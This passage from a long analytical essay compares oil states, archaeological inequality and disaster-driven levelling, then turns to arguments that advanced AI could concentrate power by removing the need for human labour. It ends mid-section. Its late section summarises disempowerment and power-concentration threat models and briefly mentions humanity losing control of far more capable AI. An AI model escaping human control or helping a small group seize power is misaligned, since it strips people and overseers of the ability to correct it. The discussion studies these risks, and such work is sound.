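Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s.

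The table shows the yearly chance that a country would become a democracy, by the value of the oil and gas it produced per person.

| Period | Less than $100 | More than $100 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Over 22 years, a yearly chance of 3.70% adds up to about 56%, and one of 1.56% to about 29%.

Andersen and Ross then compared each country with itself over time, as Haber and Menaldo had done, but allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after a chosen year. When that year was 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) in the later period lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. When it was 1984, the loss was 4.7 points. These effects are modest, and even among oil producers after 1984, oil explained only about 3% of the variation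 in democracy scores within countries. Andersen and Ross expect the effect on autocracies to be larger, because their calculation includes democracies, where other studies find no effect on average.

### What the disagreement turns on

Neither side finds much evidence that oil harmed democracy before the 1970s. They disagree about whether that period is relevant to the present and what would have happened to oil states without oil.

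Haber and Menaldo observe that most resource-reliant countries eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that other countries moved towards democracy faster after about 1980, so oil may have slowed its producers' progress. Another of Haber and Menaldo's tests is less open to this criticism because it compared oil states with countries in the same region that did not rely on resources. When Andersen and Ross repeated that test in four versions, allowing for a change in oil's effect after 1980, the effect became more negative in all four, and the change was statistically significant in three.

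Comparing oil states with countries that lack oil still does not isolate the effect of oil. Many large producers are in the Middle East, while much of the democratisation of the 1980s and 1990s took place in Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa. If Middle Eastern rulers survived for other reasons, such as military support from abroad, researchers could wrongly attribute their survival to oil. Andersen and Ross also admit they cannot prove that nationalisation made the difference, because the data on it are too poor.

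Latin America fits the theory least well. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries there had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil had been more likely to become democracies. He attributes this to oil revenue, which lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from giving everyone the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of British reform, the elite wants to avoid that tax.

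By 2015 there were hundreds of studies of resources and politics, according to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015). *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis, found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy, which varied a good deal between regions and kinds of institutions. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a literature review, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Other researchers who use long time series find no reliable long-run effect.

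Oil has probably helped some autocracies survive since the 1970s, though how much is uncertain. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is weaker. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while relying on oil revenue, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and his successor.

### Living standards are a different matter

Oil does not, as a rule, make ordinary citizens poor, although people often take the "resource curse" to mean that it does. Some studies find that resource-rich countries grow more slowly, but a country can become rich when it finds oil, grow slowly afterwards and still be far richer than it was before. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, names Norway and Botswana as successes among resource-rich countries.

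How well people in an oil state live depends heavily on how many of them share the revenue. Kuwait and Nigeria relied almost equally on fuel exports in the 1990s, but Kuwait had fewer than 2 million inhabitants and Nigeria had more than 100 million. Life expectancy was over 20 years higher in Kuwait. A small population does not guarantee that rulers will share the revenue, though. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after its oil boom began in the 1990s, yet most of its people stayed poor. A French court later convicted the president's son of laundering embezzled public money.

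Oil wealth is compatible with almost any standard of living. Where rulers share it, citizens can live very well, but they don't necessarily have any say over how much they get or who else gets it. Kuwait, Norway and Alaska have all spread oil money widely, but they decide what happens to it in very different ways.

### Citizens and migrants in Kuwait

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended partly on customs duties and on money from pearl merchants. In 1938, the year drillers struck oil, the merchants made the emir accept an elected council. He dissolved it within six months. Once oil exports began in 1946, he no longer needed the merchants' money.

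Kuwait has nearly 5 million inhabitants, about a third of them citizens. In the financial year 2023–24, the government received about 21.5 billion dinars from oil, roughly 90% of its revenue. That is around $45,000 for each citizen. The state oil company and its subsidiaries employ only about 1% of the country's workers.

Citizens pay no income tax. They receive free health care and education, cheap fuel and electricity, and help with housing. About four in five employed citizens work for the government. Salaries and subsidies take up most of the budget, so the ruling family does not keep all of the surplus.

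Kuwaitis have also had more political influence than most people in the Gulf. Their National Assembly, which first met in 1963, could question ministers and block laws. But the emir suspended it in 1976 and 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled emir needed his citizens' loyalty and promised to restore the constitution. Elections followed in 1992. In May 2024 another emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

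Since 2024 the government has also withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. People who lost citizenship also risked losing their benefits. Most citizens have received generous benefits for a long time, but the ruler can decide who counts as a citizen.

In Kuwait, foreigners do most of the work in private companies and homes. They cannot vote, and very few can become citizens. Their right to stay normally depends on an employer's sponsorship, and they often need that employer's consent to change jobs. Since July 2025, foreign employees of private companies have also needed their employer's approval to leave the country. In 2016, Kuwait set a minimum wage of 60 dinars a month, about $200, for domestic workers.

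This resembles the restrictions on serfs, but migrants choose to come, often because they can earn more than at home. Kuwait needs a lot of labour, even though its oil industry needs little. Most of its workers are people it can deport if they make trouble, and oil revenue continues even when work stops on a building site.

### Norway had a democracy before it had oil

Norway already had a constitution, independent courts and an experienced civil service when it found its first large oilfield in 1969. The constitution dated from 1814, and all men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913. The country also had some practice in controlling natural wealth. Laws from the early twentieth century let private companies build hydroelectric plants on condition that the waterfalls and installations would later pass to the state without compensation.

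Norway applied a similar principle to oil. It founded a state oil company in 1972, took direct stakes in many fields, and now taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. Most of the rent therefore goes to the government, as it does in Kuwait. Extraction employs only about 2% of Norwegian workers.

In 1990 Norway's parliament created a fund to save the country's oil revenue. By 2025 it was worth about 20 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion), or about $350,000 per inhabitant. Under the current guideline, the government spends an average of about 3% of its value a year, which is the fund's expected return after inflation. This pays for a fifth to a quarter of the state budget.

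Norway and Kuwait both have savings funds, and Kuwait's dates from 1953, so the fund cannot explain why Norway stayed democratic. It matters more that Norwegian voters can remove the people who control their fund, and that the government still raises most of its money by taxing work, spending and ordinary businesses. The government would therefore soon be in trouble if Norwegians stopped working. Fuel exports were 13.5% of Norway's GDP in 1995, against 46% of Kuwait's.

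Norway is only one country, and it was already fairly rich when it found oil, so nobody can tell which of its advantages mattered most. But it shows that a government can collect a large surplus from a small workforce and still answer to its voters. Ross notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska, which has about 740,000 residents, pays them part of its oil wealth directly. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million, several times its annual budget, and spent the money within a few years. Many Alaskans thought politicians had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state can spend only the fund's earnings.

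Residents have received a yearly dividend from these earnings since 1982. Everyone who qualifies, including children, gets the same amount without having to work for it. The first payment was $1,000. Later ones have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and the 2025 payment was $1,000. A family of four received $4,000 that year, enough to supplement a low income but not enough to live on.

The dividend distributes only part of the surplus, because oil companies keep their profits and the state spends much of its revenue on public services. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, so it shares one feature of a rentier state. But Alaskans have fought hard over the oil money at elections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who pay little tax lose interest in how their government spends money.

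In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election after promising much larger payments, but the legislature refused to fund most of what he asked for. The state's supreme court had ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which politicians have to approve each year.

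## What the cases share and where they differ

Kuwait and Norway both collect most of their oil rent with a tiny workforce, but Norwegians can vote out the politicians who control the money, while Kuwaitis can't remove their emir. An elite's need for workers therefore doesn't by itself determine who controls a surplus. The table applies the four questions to all seven cases.

| Case | Was the product easy to measure, store and seize? | Which scarce asset could someone own? | Could producers leave, refuse or revolt? | Did the elite need them? |
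|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plough farming | Grain, but no collectors at first | Land, ox teams | Yes, on worse land | At harvest |
| Mesopotamian grain stores | Barley, with written accounts | Irrigated land, in part | Unclear; leavers lost rations | As workers and soldiers |
| First states | Cereals yes, roots no | Canals, once dug | More easily before the canals | As taxpayers and diggers |
| Serfdom and slavery | Grain, sugar | People | Only against law and force | Heavily |
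| English enclosure | Cash rents | Land | Free to leave, little say | As tenants and labourers |
| British factories | Sales revenue | Machines, buildings | Strikes, riots, later votes | Every day |
| Oil states | Metered exports | Oilfields | Citizens sometimes, migrants rarely | Very few of them |

### Conditions that recur

In every case the elite took something fairly easy to measure and keep. Having such a surplus was not enough to create a ruling class, since the villagers of Çatalhöyük stored grain for centuries without one. It may not have been necessary either, because the replication of Mayshar and colleagues' study linked heavier reliance on farming to more hierarchy, whatever the crop.

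Every row also includes a scarce asset, though it isn't always land. Russian landlords had more land than they could use, so they secured their income by preventing the people who worked it from leaving. Mesopotamia is the least certain case, because nobody knows how much of the land the temples owned.

Somebody also had to enforce the elite's claim, a recurring condition that the four questions leave out. The rich graves at Provadia stopped when salt production did, whereas wealth gaps lasted where rulers protected property. Bohemian officials sent runaway serfs back, Parliament made enclosure awards binding, and the army put down the Swing riots. Force did not always come at the start. A hoe farmer who traded away a field, or a weaver who took a factory job, may have preferred the deal to the alternatives, but enforcement mattered later, when people wanted a different deal.

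### Conditions that work in both directions

Scarce labour helped English peasants out of serfdom, largely because landlords competed for workers. In Estonia it pushed peasants further into serfdom, largely because landlords returned each other's runaways.

An elite that needs its producers has reason to make concessions to them and to stop them from leaving. Oil weakens both reasons because the ruler's revenue depends little on most people's work. Kuwait's sponsorship rules for migrants suggest that the motive to stop workers from leaving remains wherever their labor is still needed.

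Governments protected producers as well as elites. Babylonian kings cancelled debts, and the British Parliament, which had let large landowners overrule small ones, later paid for schools. Grain stores and canals fed people but also made it harder for them to leave. Nobody could predict the outcome of a new case by counting the conditions in the table, because the outcome depended on how strong each condition was and what else was present.

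### Cases chosen for their outcome

All seven cases are well known because control became concentrated in them, at least for a time. Suppose 40 of 100 societies with storable grain and scarce land end up with a powerful elite. A historian who studies seven of those 40 will find both conditions every time and may conclude that they always produce an elite, when they do so only 40% of the time.

The seven cases are also not independent of each other. The grain stores and the canals were both on the Mesopotamian plain, and the same Parliament passed the enclosure acts and the factory laws.

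The studies of Estonian manors, Bohemian villages and Mesopotamian map squares avoid the selection problem because they included places where little changed. They can therefore show that a condition made concentration more likely, but not that it made concentration inevitable or would have the same effect elsewhere.

A better check is to look for societies that had a surplus but no lasting elite. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) describes early farmers this way. In the Carpathian Basin, around modern Hungary, equality seems to have lasted much longer. ClassiCult's *Farming did not lead to entrenched economic inequality in ancient Carpathian communities* reports that Paul Duffy and colleagues surveyed 110 sites from about 6000 to 1000 BCE and found no sign of a permanent wealth gap. This fits poorly with the theory that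 ploughs made inequality last, since the region lies well inside western Eurasia.

### Teotihuacan, Mohenjo-daro and Trypillia

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that people have often lived in large settlements without kings and have sometimes got rid of rulers they already had. Three of their examples have since become test cases because archaeologists can measure the houses there.

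**Teotihuacan**, in central Mexico, had about 100,000 inhabitants at its height, between roughly 200 and 550 CE. Most lived in walled apartment compounds shared by several households. Wide Urban World (2014), archaeologist Michael Smith's blog, dates most of the two thousand compounds to a burst of building around 200 CE, some of it on top of older houses and irrigated fields. Smith and his colleagues calculated a Gini of about 0.12 from the compounds, half that of a typical early farming village. Smith first thought the figure was a mistake, according to El Universal. But the average household had about 200 square metres, compared with 25 for a typical Aztec dwelling centuries later. Male commoners were also less than a centimetre shorter than men buried near the city's central pyramid, which suggests that both groups grew up eating similar food.

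Smith expects the figure to rise somewhat with more data. It covers only the compounds. In *Apartment Compounds, Households, and Population in the Ancient City of Teotihuacan, Mexico*, Smith, Chatterjee and colleagues also count 545 low-status residences, which were probably small buildings of mud brick or other perishable materials. They also list about 2,000 intermediate and 280 high-status residences.

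Good housing does not rule out powerful rulers either. Somebody had to organise the clearing of the old houses and fields, and Smith does not know whether it was rulers or residents. At about the same time, more than 100 people were sacrificed at the Feathered Serpent Pyramid. Graeber and Wengrow think the residents later turned away from such displays and put their labour into housing instead. That order is hard to reconcile with Smith's date for the compounds.

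**Mohenjo-daro**, in what is now Pakistan, was one of the largest cities of the Indus civilisation (about 2600 to 1900 BCE). It had planned streets, drains and standard weights, but excavators have found no palaces or royal tombs. Green, Alam and Petrie (2026), in *Inequality declined in the Bronze Age city of Mohenjo-daro*, used house plans drawn a century ago to calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.44. Kohler and colleagues found a lower average, 0.37, for sites with a long history of farming, but their sample included many villages. The Gini is above 0.6 for the cities of Ur and Ugarit, and 0.86 for Knossos, which had a palace. In one district of Mohenjo-daro with datable layers, it fell from 0.39 around 2500 BCE to 0.23 around 2100 BCE.

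A review of the study on the website Harappa.com points out that the first of those figures rests on 12 houses and the second on 35. It also describes a more basic objection by the archaeologist Massimo Vidale. He argues that excavators have dug only the raised mounds, where the elite lived, and that the suburbs of ordinary people lie under some eight metres of silt. The Gini would then mostly compare rich households with each other. Vidale thinks some of the larger buildings were the palaces of competing elite groups. Green is unpersuaded that rulers could have gone unnoticed for so long. "Kings are not subtle," he told National Geographic in *Did this ancient society thrive without elites?*

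**The Trypillia mega-sites**, mostly in Ukraine, covered up to 320 hectares and housed around 10,000 people each between about 4200 and 3600 BCE. *Trypillia mega-sites* (Hofmann, Müller-Scheeßel and Müller, 2024) measured about 7,000 houses at 38 settlements of the wider Trypillia culture, mostly from magnetic surveys that detect burnt clay. The overall Gini was 0.24, and larger settlements were no more unequal than small ones. As people gathered in larger settlements, the typical Gini fell from about 0.25 to 0.20. It rose again after 3800 BCE and passed 0.30 in some of the small settlements to which people later dispersed.

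Hofmann and colleagues infer that the residents shared an egalitarian ideology and had ways to redistribute surplus, and that the return of inequality was one reason people left the mega-sites. House sizes can't establish either claim, because floor area is only a rough guide to wealth, especially among cattle farmers. The calculation also leaves out the large communal buildings. That is reasonable because nobody lived in them, but whoever ran them might have controlled a good deal of food. Inequality was highest after people dispersed, so it could have been a result of the dispersal as well as a cause.

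Of the three, Trypillia has the best measurements, while Teotihuacan is the clearest evidence that a very large city could house most of its people well. None of them rules out an elite. In a review of *The Dawn of Everything*, the historian Walter Scheidel objected that such exceptions do not change the long-run trend towards states and hierarchy. That is a fair description of the trend, but exceptions this large mean the trend is not a universal rule.

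### Why no single story fits

In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) tested whether inequality simply follows from growth in population or political complexity. They used the worldwide database of house sizes and counted the levels of each society's political hierarchy, from one, where all settlements had equal rank, to six in Roman England. The number of levels explained only 16% of the variation in Gini coefficients between sites, and 27% among sites with at least 50 measured houses.

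In hierarchies with three or more levels, the most unequal sites were much more unequal than elsewhere, but other sites stayed fairly equal. Larger populations showed the same pattern. Feinman and colleagues conclude that scale raised the potential for inequality but did not determine how much resulted. The timing also varied, and in Mexico and its neighbours the largest rise in inequality came centuries after the first cities.

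Regional experts then rated how far each society concentrated power in a few hands, based on its economy, leadership and architecture. At sites with 50 or more houses, combining this rating with the number of levels in the settlement hierarchy raised the share of variation in inequality explained from 27% to 42%. Of the 29 leading settlements with collective government in hierarchies of at least three levels, only Xochicalco and Tenochtitlan in Mexico were more unequal than autocratic centres of the same rank would typically have been.

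These ratings may be circular. An expert may have rated a city as autocratic partly because it had a palace, which may also have raised the city's Gini. The experts also coded government and houses at the same time, so their knowledge of one could have influenced how they coded the other.

The eight leading settlements with a Gini above 0.75, including Babylon and Knossos, were all in parts of the world with herd animals and metals. Feinman and colleagues call these external resources because a ruler can accumulate and monopolise them without relying heavily on local labour. They avoid saying that herds or metals caused autocracy. Feinman goes further in an essay for a general audience, *Archaeology Can Now Tell Us How People Have Muffled and Challenged Economic Inequality Across History*, and writes that governments financed this way are likely to concentrate power. His claim closely resembles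 the theory of the rentier state and has the same weakness, since regions with metals and herds differed from other regions in many other ways.

If unequal settlements had been more stable, that could explain why inequality became common. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) compared each site's Gini coefficient with how long people had lived there continuously, relative to the regional average. More unequal sites had lasted slightly longer. The link was stronger in larger settlement systems, but it was weak when size and rank were held constant (p = 0.06).

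Inequality itself probably did not keep these places going. Sites that had already existed for a long time were no more unequal than younger ones, and unequal sites did not survive longer after the date of the houses archaeologists measured. Lawrence and colleagues think inequality and long survival both came from being a large centre, which had more varied trades and could draw food from the villages around it. They could not test whether those villages died out sooner as a result. Teotihuacan, Mohenjo-daro, Athens and Monte Albán in Mexico all lasted a long time with low Ginis for their size, so extreme inequality was not necessary for survival.

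### Whether only disasters reduce inequality

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel offers the best-known general theory of how inequality falls. He argues that only four things have ever reduced it greatly: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. Plague makes labour scarce. When a state collapses, the officials and landowners who lived off it lose their income. In the world wars, governments taxed the rich heavily and controlled rents, while bombs and inflation destroyed fortunes. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of all income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945.

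Scheidel claims that large reductions in inequality require a disaster, but not that every disaster causes one. Many apparent counterexamples are consistent with his claim because they show only that disasters sometimes fail to reduce inequality. Feinman and colleagues found that inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended around 410 CE but rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined around 600 CE. They consider their sample too small for a full test.

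The economic historian Guido Alfani has assembled the longest series of data on wealth inequality in Europe. According to the history website Brewminate, governments in much of Europe taxed wealth rather than income before modern times, and Britain had no personal income tax until 1799. Alfani's project, which began in 2012, therefore relies heavily on local property tax records, especially from Italy. He estimates that the richest tenth of households' share of total wealth fell by 15 to 20 percentage points after the Black Death and did not recover until the late seventeenth century. Inequality then kept rising until the First World War, even in places where the economy stagnated.

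The two big falls in inequality in Alfani's series, after 1348 and after 1914, both fit Scheidel's theory. But the plague of 1630 killed perhaps a third of the people in northern Italy and barely reduced inequality there. Alfani attributes the difference to changes in how estates were inherited. After the Black Death, heirs divided up estates and sold parts of them, often to people whose wages had risen. By 1630, many rich families had put their property under legal arrangements that prevented heirs from splitting or selling it.

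Critics need an example of a large peacetime fall in inequality to refute Scheidel. They often cite Latin America, where the average Gini for income dropped from about 0.53 to 0.50 in the decade after 2000 as schooling spread and governments paid cash to poor families. The improvement was real but small, and inequality had been very high to begin with.

Sweden is a more serious challenge to Scheidel's argument. It fought in neither world war, yet the share of private wealth owned by its richest 1% fell from over half before the First World War to less than a fifth by 1980. Scheidel replies that the wars still threatened Sweden and led it to mobilise and raise taxes. The economist Daniel Waldenström gives more weight to ordinary people buying homes and saving for pensions. Late Victorian Britain would be another strong case, but only if the disputed estimates showing that its inequality fell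 are right.

It is also hard to decide which reforms count as peaceful. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich give up power because they fear a revolution that never happens. Scheidel similarly treats some land reforms, such as South Korea's, as products of war or the fear of communism. But if a threat counts as violence, hardly any reform of the past two centuries could be a counterexample to his thesis. Disasters probably do account for most of the largest and fastest reductions in inequality on record, but the evidence that nothing else can produce a large reduction is weaker.

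### Less inequality with the same elite in control

Inequality can fall without an elite losing control of the surplus. Suppose a country's ruler receives all its oil revenue, 1,000 units a year, and his 100 subjects have no other income. He keeps 100 units and gives each subject 9. The Gini coefficient is only about 0.09, lower than at any of the settlements above, but the ruler alone decides whether the payments continue next year.

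The Soviet Union came closer to this than most real countries. The 1917 revolution destroyed the old landowners and factory owners, and incomes later became much more equal than under the tsars. But party officials decided how much grain to take from the countryside, and in 1932 and 1933 they took so much that millions starved.

Elites can also lose one form of control and keep another. English lords lost their serfs and Barbados planters lost their slaves, but both kept their land.

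The reverse happened around Teotihuacan. Whoever governed the city lost power around 600 CE, and differences in house size across the region grew.

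## Arguments over whether these mechanisms carry over to advanced AI

Even Kuwait's emir needs some people to produce oil, and many more to cook, build and guard. Several writers expect advanced AI to remove most of the need for these workers. Whoever owns the machines could then control most of what a society produces, with less reason to share it than any landlord or emir has had. The argument has four steps.

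1. **AI systems come to do most paid work.** OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

2. **The systems run on machines that someone owns.** Large models need compute, meaning specialised chips in data centres. Companies usually charge for their use by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. They know how much each customer uses and can cut off anyone who doesn't pay.

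3. **Owners and governments need fewer people.** Companies can do without most of their staff, and a government can live on taxes from a few AI companies. If machines can also fight and keep order, it needs fewer soldiers and police.

4. **Strikes and revolts lose their force.** A strike costs an employer little if machines do the work, and troops can't change sides if there are hardly any troops.

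Any of the steps could fail. AI might do most office work and still leave builders and nurses with plenty of bargaining power, or it might replace nearly everyone while voters keep control of the revenue. (A military coup using AI would be a separate route to power, since it could succeed while most people still had jobs.)

### Three accounts of lost leverage

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why states and large companies look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI provides the income instead, powerful actors stop investing in people because they no longer gain from it, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse".

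The model for this is the oil state, but Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI. An oil state's ruler has some reason to develop other industries because the oil will eventually run out, and he still has to hire officials and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. A rise in the share from company taxes would be an ambiguous warning sign, because it would also happen if voters decided to tax AI companies heavily and spend the money on themselves.

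*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If AI replaces people as workers, officials, artists and even companions, both kinds of influence weaken. Losing influence in one area can then lead to losing it in another, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to lobby against laws that would slow them down.

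In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people stay well off but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. No elite has to plan either outcome, or even benefit from it in the end, unlike in Girsu or Kuwait, where a known family controlled the surplus. Firms that insist on human approval for every decision would lose to firms that don't, so owners might gradually hand over control as well.

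*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) is more concerned with small groups of people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also published her article, Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take away from a person. That is too strong, since slaveholders took it for centuries, though even they needed overseers, militiamen and neighbours who returned runaways. Her main point is that running a huge company or invading a country now requires thousands of people to cooperate, and AI could remove that limit.

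AI would also make it easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants more done has to find, persuade and manage people with the right skills, and organisations become clumsy beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire could pay to run more copies of a system. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins, but a few people decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears about those decisions.

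### When capital replaces labour

Trammell and Patel (2025) give the economic version of the argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As owners accumulate tools, each tool earns less and workers become more valuable, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. In Allen's model, this process ended the pause in British wage growth.

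A standard formula in economics shows what could change:

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

K is capital, L is labour, c is a constant, and σ measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. If capital receives 40% of all income and capital per worker then grows tenfold, capital's share falls to about 6% when σ is 0.5 but rises to about 68% when σ is 2. With σ at 2, the share approaches 100% as capital per worker keeps growing.

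Allen's estimate for Britain around 1810 corresponds to a σ of about 0.2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 later studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy either. Trammell and Patel expect capable enough AI and robots to push σ above 1. The old estimates can't test this prediction, because no earlier machine could work entirely without people.

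Wages don't have to fall when the labour share does. With a σ of 2, each worker in the formula still earns more as capital grows, but workers' earnings make up a smaller part of a much larger total. Wages can fall if AI becomes a direct substitute for workers in the same jobs. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise in the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines take over the last tasks. Drago and Laine use these simulations, as do Kulveit and colleagues.

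### The income share of the richest 1%

Some made-up but not unrealistic numbers show how much a lower labour share could do by itself. Suppose the richest 1% receive 10% of all labour income and 35% of all capital income. If labour receives 60% of national income, the share of the richest 1% is

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 35% = 20%

If the labour share drops to 10% and nothing else changes, it is

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 35% = 32.5%

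Even if wages disappeared, the richest 1% would get at most 35% of total income. Their share could go much higher only if ownership became more concentrated. If they received 60% of capital income, for example, their share in the second case would be 55%. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated because the wealth of people who save more would keep growing faster than everyone else's, and nothing would push returns back down.

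The calculation leaves out taxes, and a government could reverse the whole increase by taxing capital income and redistributing the revenue. It also leaves out pensions. Workers' contributions fund many state pensions and would shrink along with wages, while private pension funds own shares and might gain. The calculation also ignores growth. If total income grew fivefold, the other 99% would have about four times as much as before, despite their smaller share. It leaves out political power too, and two countries with the same 32.5% could differ as much as Norway and Kuwait in who decides how the money is used.

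### Oil and established democracies

Oil is the closest precedent for revenue without workers, and the evidence shows less harm than the word "curse" suggests. Norway, Britain and the United States kept their institutions while producing oil. Drago and Laine accept this and cite research that found no harm from oil discoveries in countries that were already fairly democratic. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

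Some of the claims about living standards are wrong. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Figures that Drago and Laine quote show that this is a poor description of Oman, where child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the researchers who made this comparison, think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

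Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI. The government could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising. A ruler who had made concessions out of fear could also withdraw them once he felt safe.

Norway also offers only limited reassurance. Its government is still funded mainly by ordinary taxes, so its democracy has never been tested under a state that hardly needs its people, and neither has any other country's.

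Oil states also differ from an AI economy in who buys their product. They sell to foreigners, so their revenue hardly depends on whether their own citizens can afford petrol. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no foreign wage earners to sell to. Drago and Laine reply that states, companies and rich individuals could trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves. That is possible, but it would be a huge change from an economy like that of the United States, where consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

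### Slavery and labour that can be owned

The owner of an AI system holds labour as property, as a planter in Barbados did, but can also copy it, which changes who gets the surplus. The supply of captives was limited, so in Domar's formula a buyer paid for nearly everything an enslaved person would produce beyond upkeep. If anyone with chips can start another AI worker, competition pushes the price of its work down towards the cost of the chips and electricity. The surplus then goes to the owners of whatever stays scarce, which might be the chips, the power supply, or a model that no rival can match.

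Forced labour is a poor comparison for the people whom AI replaces. Landlords and planters used force because workers were scarce. Someone with plenty of machine labour has no reason to stop people from leaving. People without useful work would be more like Estonian peasants after emancipation, whom landlords could evict, than like serfs.

These arguments don't settle whether AI systems have interests of their own. Enslaved people did, and if AI systems do too, owning them could be wrong regardless of the effect on human wages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the rights of digital beings among the questions societies might have to answer quickly.

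The analogy also depends on owners being able to control what they own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "extinction doctrine" for the opposite expectation, that humanity will lose control of AI far more capable than itself. In that case, it would hardly matter who owned the AI.

### Enclosure and training data

In 2003 the legal scholar James Boyle described the expansion of patents and copyright as a "second enclosure movement", which turned ideas and facts that anyone could use into private property. Critics of AI companies make a related complaint, that the companies trained their models on books, pictures and websites, often without asking, and now charge for the results.

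AI companies' use of people's writing does resemble enclosure. Many cottagers had no deed to prove their rights, and people who answered questions online never expected to need proof of theirs. Compensation also tends to go to owners, as it did in Weston Turville. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit agreed to let Google use its users' posts, reportedly for $60 million a year, and the users got no share. Some authors did better in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of about 500,000 books.

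But copying a text leaves it intact, whereas a sheep that eats grass leaves less for the next one. The harm comes later, if a model competes with the people whose work it was trained on. A model can also reduce the supply of new material. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that posting on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release.

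The remedy also differs. Returning a common to villagers would have meant removing exclusive property rights, while giving authors a right to refuse would add one. That right would also keep out universities and small firms that want to train their own models. The largest AI companies could most easily afford to pay for access, so stronger property rights might help writers but still concentrate the industry, which is close to what worried Boyle.

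### Grain and metered output

AI tokens are even easier to count than barley, because cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of work. Ahmed and Stasavage argue that rulers gave farmers a seat on the council because the rulers couldn't tell a good harvest from a bad one. A government with access to the cloud companies' records would not need to consult anyone to learn how much it could collect. An elected government could also use those records to collect money for its voters.

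Open-weight models are the AI equivalent of cassava because their use is hard to tax. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and a firm that runs such a model on its own machines makes no per-token payments. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a central problem for any tax on AI use. It is probably less serious for the largest models, which need many expensive chips that are hard to hide.

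Token counts are also a poor guide to value. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language, and two outputs of the same length, such as a cancer diagnosis and a bad poem, can differ greatly in value.

### Work that still needs people

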